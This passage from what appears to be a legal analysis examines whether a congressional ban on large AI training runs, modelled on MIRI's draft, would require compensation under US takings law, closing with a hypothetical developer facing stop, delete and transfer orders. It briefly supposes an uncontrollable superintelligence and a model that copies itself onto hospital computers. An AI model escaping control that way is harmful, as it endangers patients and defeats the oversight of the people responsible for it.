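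A government project that continued the same training would raise a similar problem. This would not always defeat the government's case, since the army keeps machine guns that private citizens may not buy, and the government went on reprocessing nuclear fuel while Barnwell stood idle. In both examples, though, the fear was about who might get hold of the guns or nuclear material. A ban meant to keep AI away from terrorists could sensibly allow one well-guarded government laboratory. MIRI fears that nobody can control a superintelligence, in which case a government laboratory is no safer than a private one. A developer would cite the government's project as evidence that officials did not believe their main argument for the ban.

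Detailed congressional findings are worth writing even though they cannot settle the nuisance question after *Lucas*. Congress could use them to explain how a training run might lead to catastrophe, what officials have learned since they encouraged the industry, and why inspections or better containment would not be enough. The government would still have to prove these points with witnesses, but it would start with its argument already laid out, and a judge applying the *Penn Central* test could give the findings some weight.

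Listing every benefit in the text of a ban would be a mistake. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment and dangerous concentrations of power. They may well be right, and mentioning these benefits could win votes in Congress, but no court has treated putting people out of work with a better product as a public nuisance. A developer would argue that Congress was making a few companies pay for a general economic policy.

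Congress should also consider that a fixed limit may allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^23 FLOP in two years. MIRI's draft would restrict research to slow this decline, but the restrictions may not fully succeed. If the original statute authorizes an agency to lower the limit, companies that buy equipment afterwards have fair warning. They would have a better argument that each reduction upset their expectations if Congress had to pass a new law every time.

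Giving owners time to convert their equipment reduces their loss, which helps the government under the Penn Central test. Cities have long given existing businesses similar grace periods when a new zoning rule outlaws them. In *City of Los Angeles v. Gage* (1954), a California court let the city close a plumbing business in a residential district without compensation after giving it five years to move. But Pennsylvania's highest court rejected the practice in 1991, in a case about an adult bookshop that had 90 days to close.

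Congress can stop the training at once and give companies time only to convert their data centres to permitted work. Allowing five more years of training would make no sense if the training might kill everyone, and it would ruin any argument that the danger is imminent. With an immediate stop, the government would not have to explain why it had let a dangerous run continue, and developers could hardly object that the conversion period was too generous.

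### Hypothetical: one developer and three orders

Suppose a company owns a data centre worth $2 billion, chips worth $3 billion, and finished model weights worth $4.5 billion because customers pay to use the model. It has also spent $500 million on an unfinished training run, which brings the total value of its property to $10 billion. It acquired all of this before Congress passed any law on AI training.

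| Order | Test | Government's best exception | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Stop all further training | Penn Central | State-law nuisance, or public safety under *M & J Coal* | No compensation |
| (b) Delete both sets of weights | Unsettled: physical taking, total loss or Penn Central | Necessity if a model is attacking people, otherwise nuisance | Depends on the evidence about these particular models |
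| (c) Transfer the chips to a government laboratory | Physical taking, as in *Horne* | Hardly any, unless the company broke the law | Government pays the chips' market value |

Under order (a), the company can keep selling access to its existing model. If the building falls to $1.5 billion, the chips fall to $2 billion, and the unfinished run becomes worthless, the company loses $2 billion, or a fifth of the total. Owners have lost far more than that without compensation, so the government might not need any exception.

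The company's best argument would be that the unfinished run is separate property and a total loss of $500 million. *Loveladies* gives this some support, because the judges there looked only at the acres that the developer still hoped to build on. But the government warned in that case that owners might sell the usable parts of their land to make the rest look worthless, and the judges answered that they would consider when an owner had divided its property. A company that moved its training run into a subsidiary while Congress was debating the ban would therefore weaken its claim.

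Order (b) destroys $5 billion of property if the unfinished run is worth what the company spent on it. The company's claim would be strongest for the finished model. Customers have been using it lawfully, and a ban like MIRI's allows other companies to keep running models of the same kind, so the government would have to explain why this one is different. That explanation would be easy if the model had copied itself onto hospital computers. If officials only suspected it might do something similar, the company would have a good chance of being paid. Its claim for the unfinished weights is weaker, since their main value lies in a training run that Congress has validly forbidden.

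The argument over order (c) would be mostly about price. If the government bans training in January and collects the chips in June, it will want to pay the $2 billion they are worth after the ban, while the company will ask for the $3 billion they were worth before it. When the government takes land, courts generally ignore any change in its price caused by the same government project, so the company would argue that the ban and the transfer were parts of one plan. That argument would be very hard to rebut if the laboratory then used the chips to finish the company's own training run.
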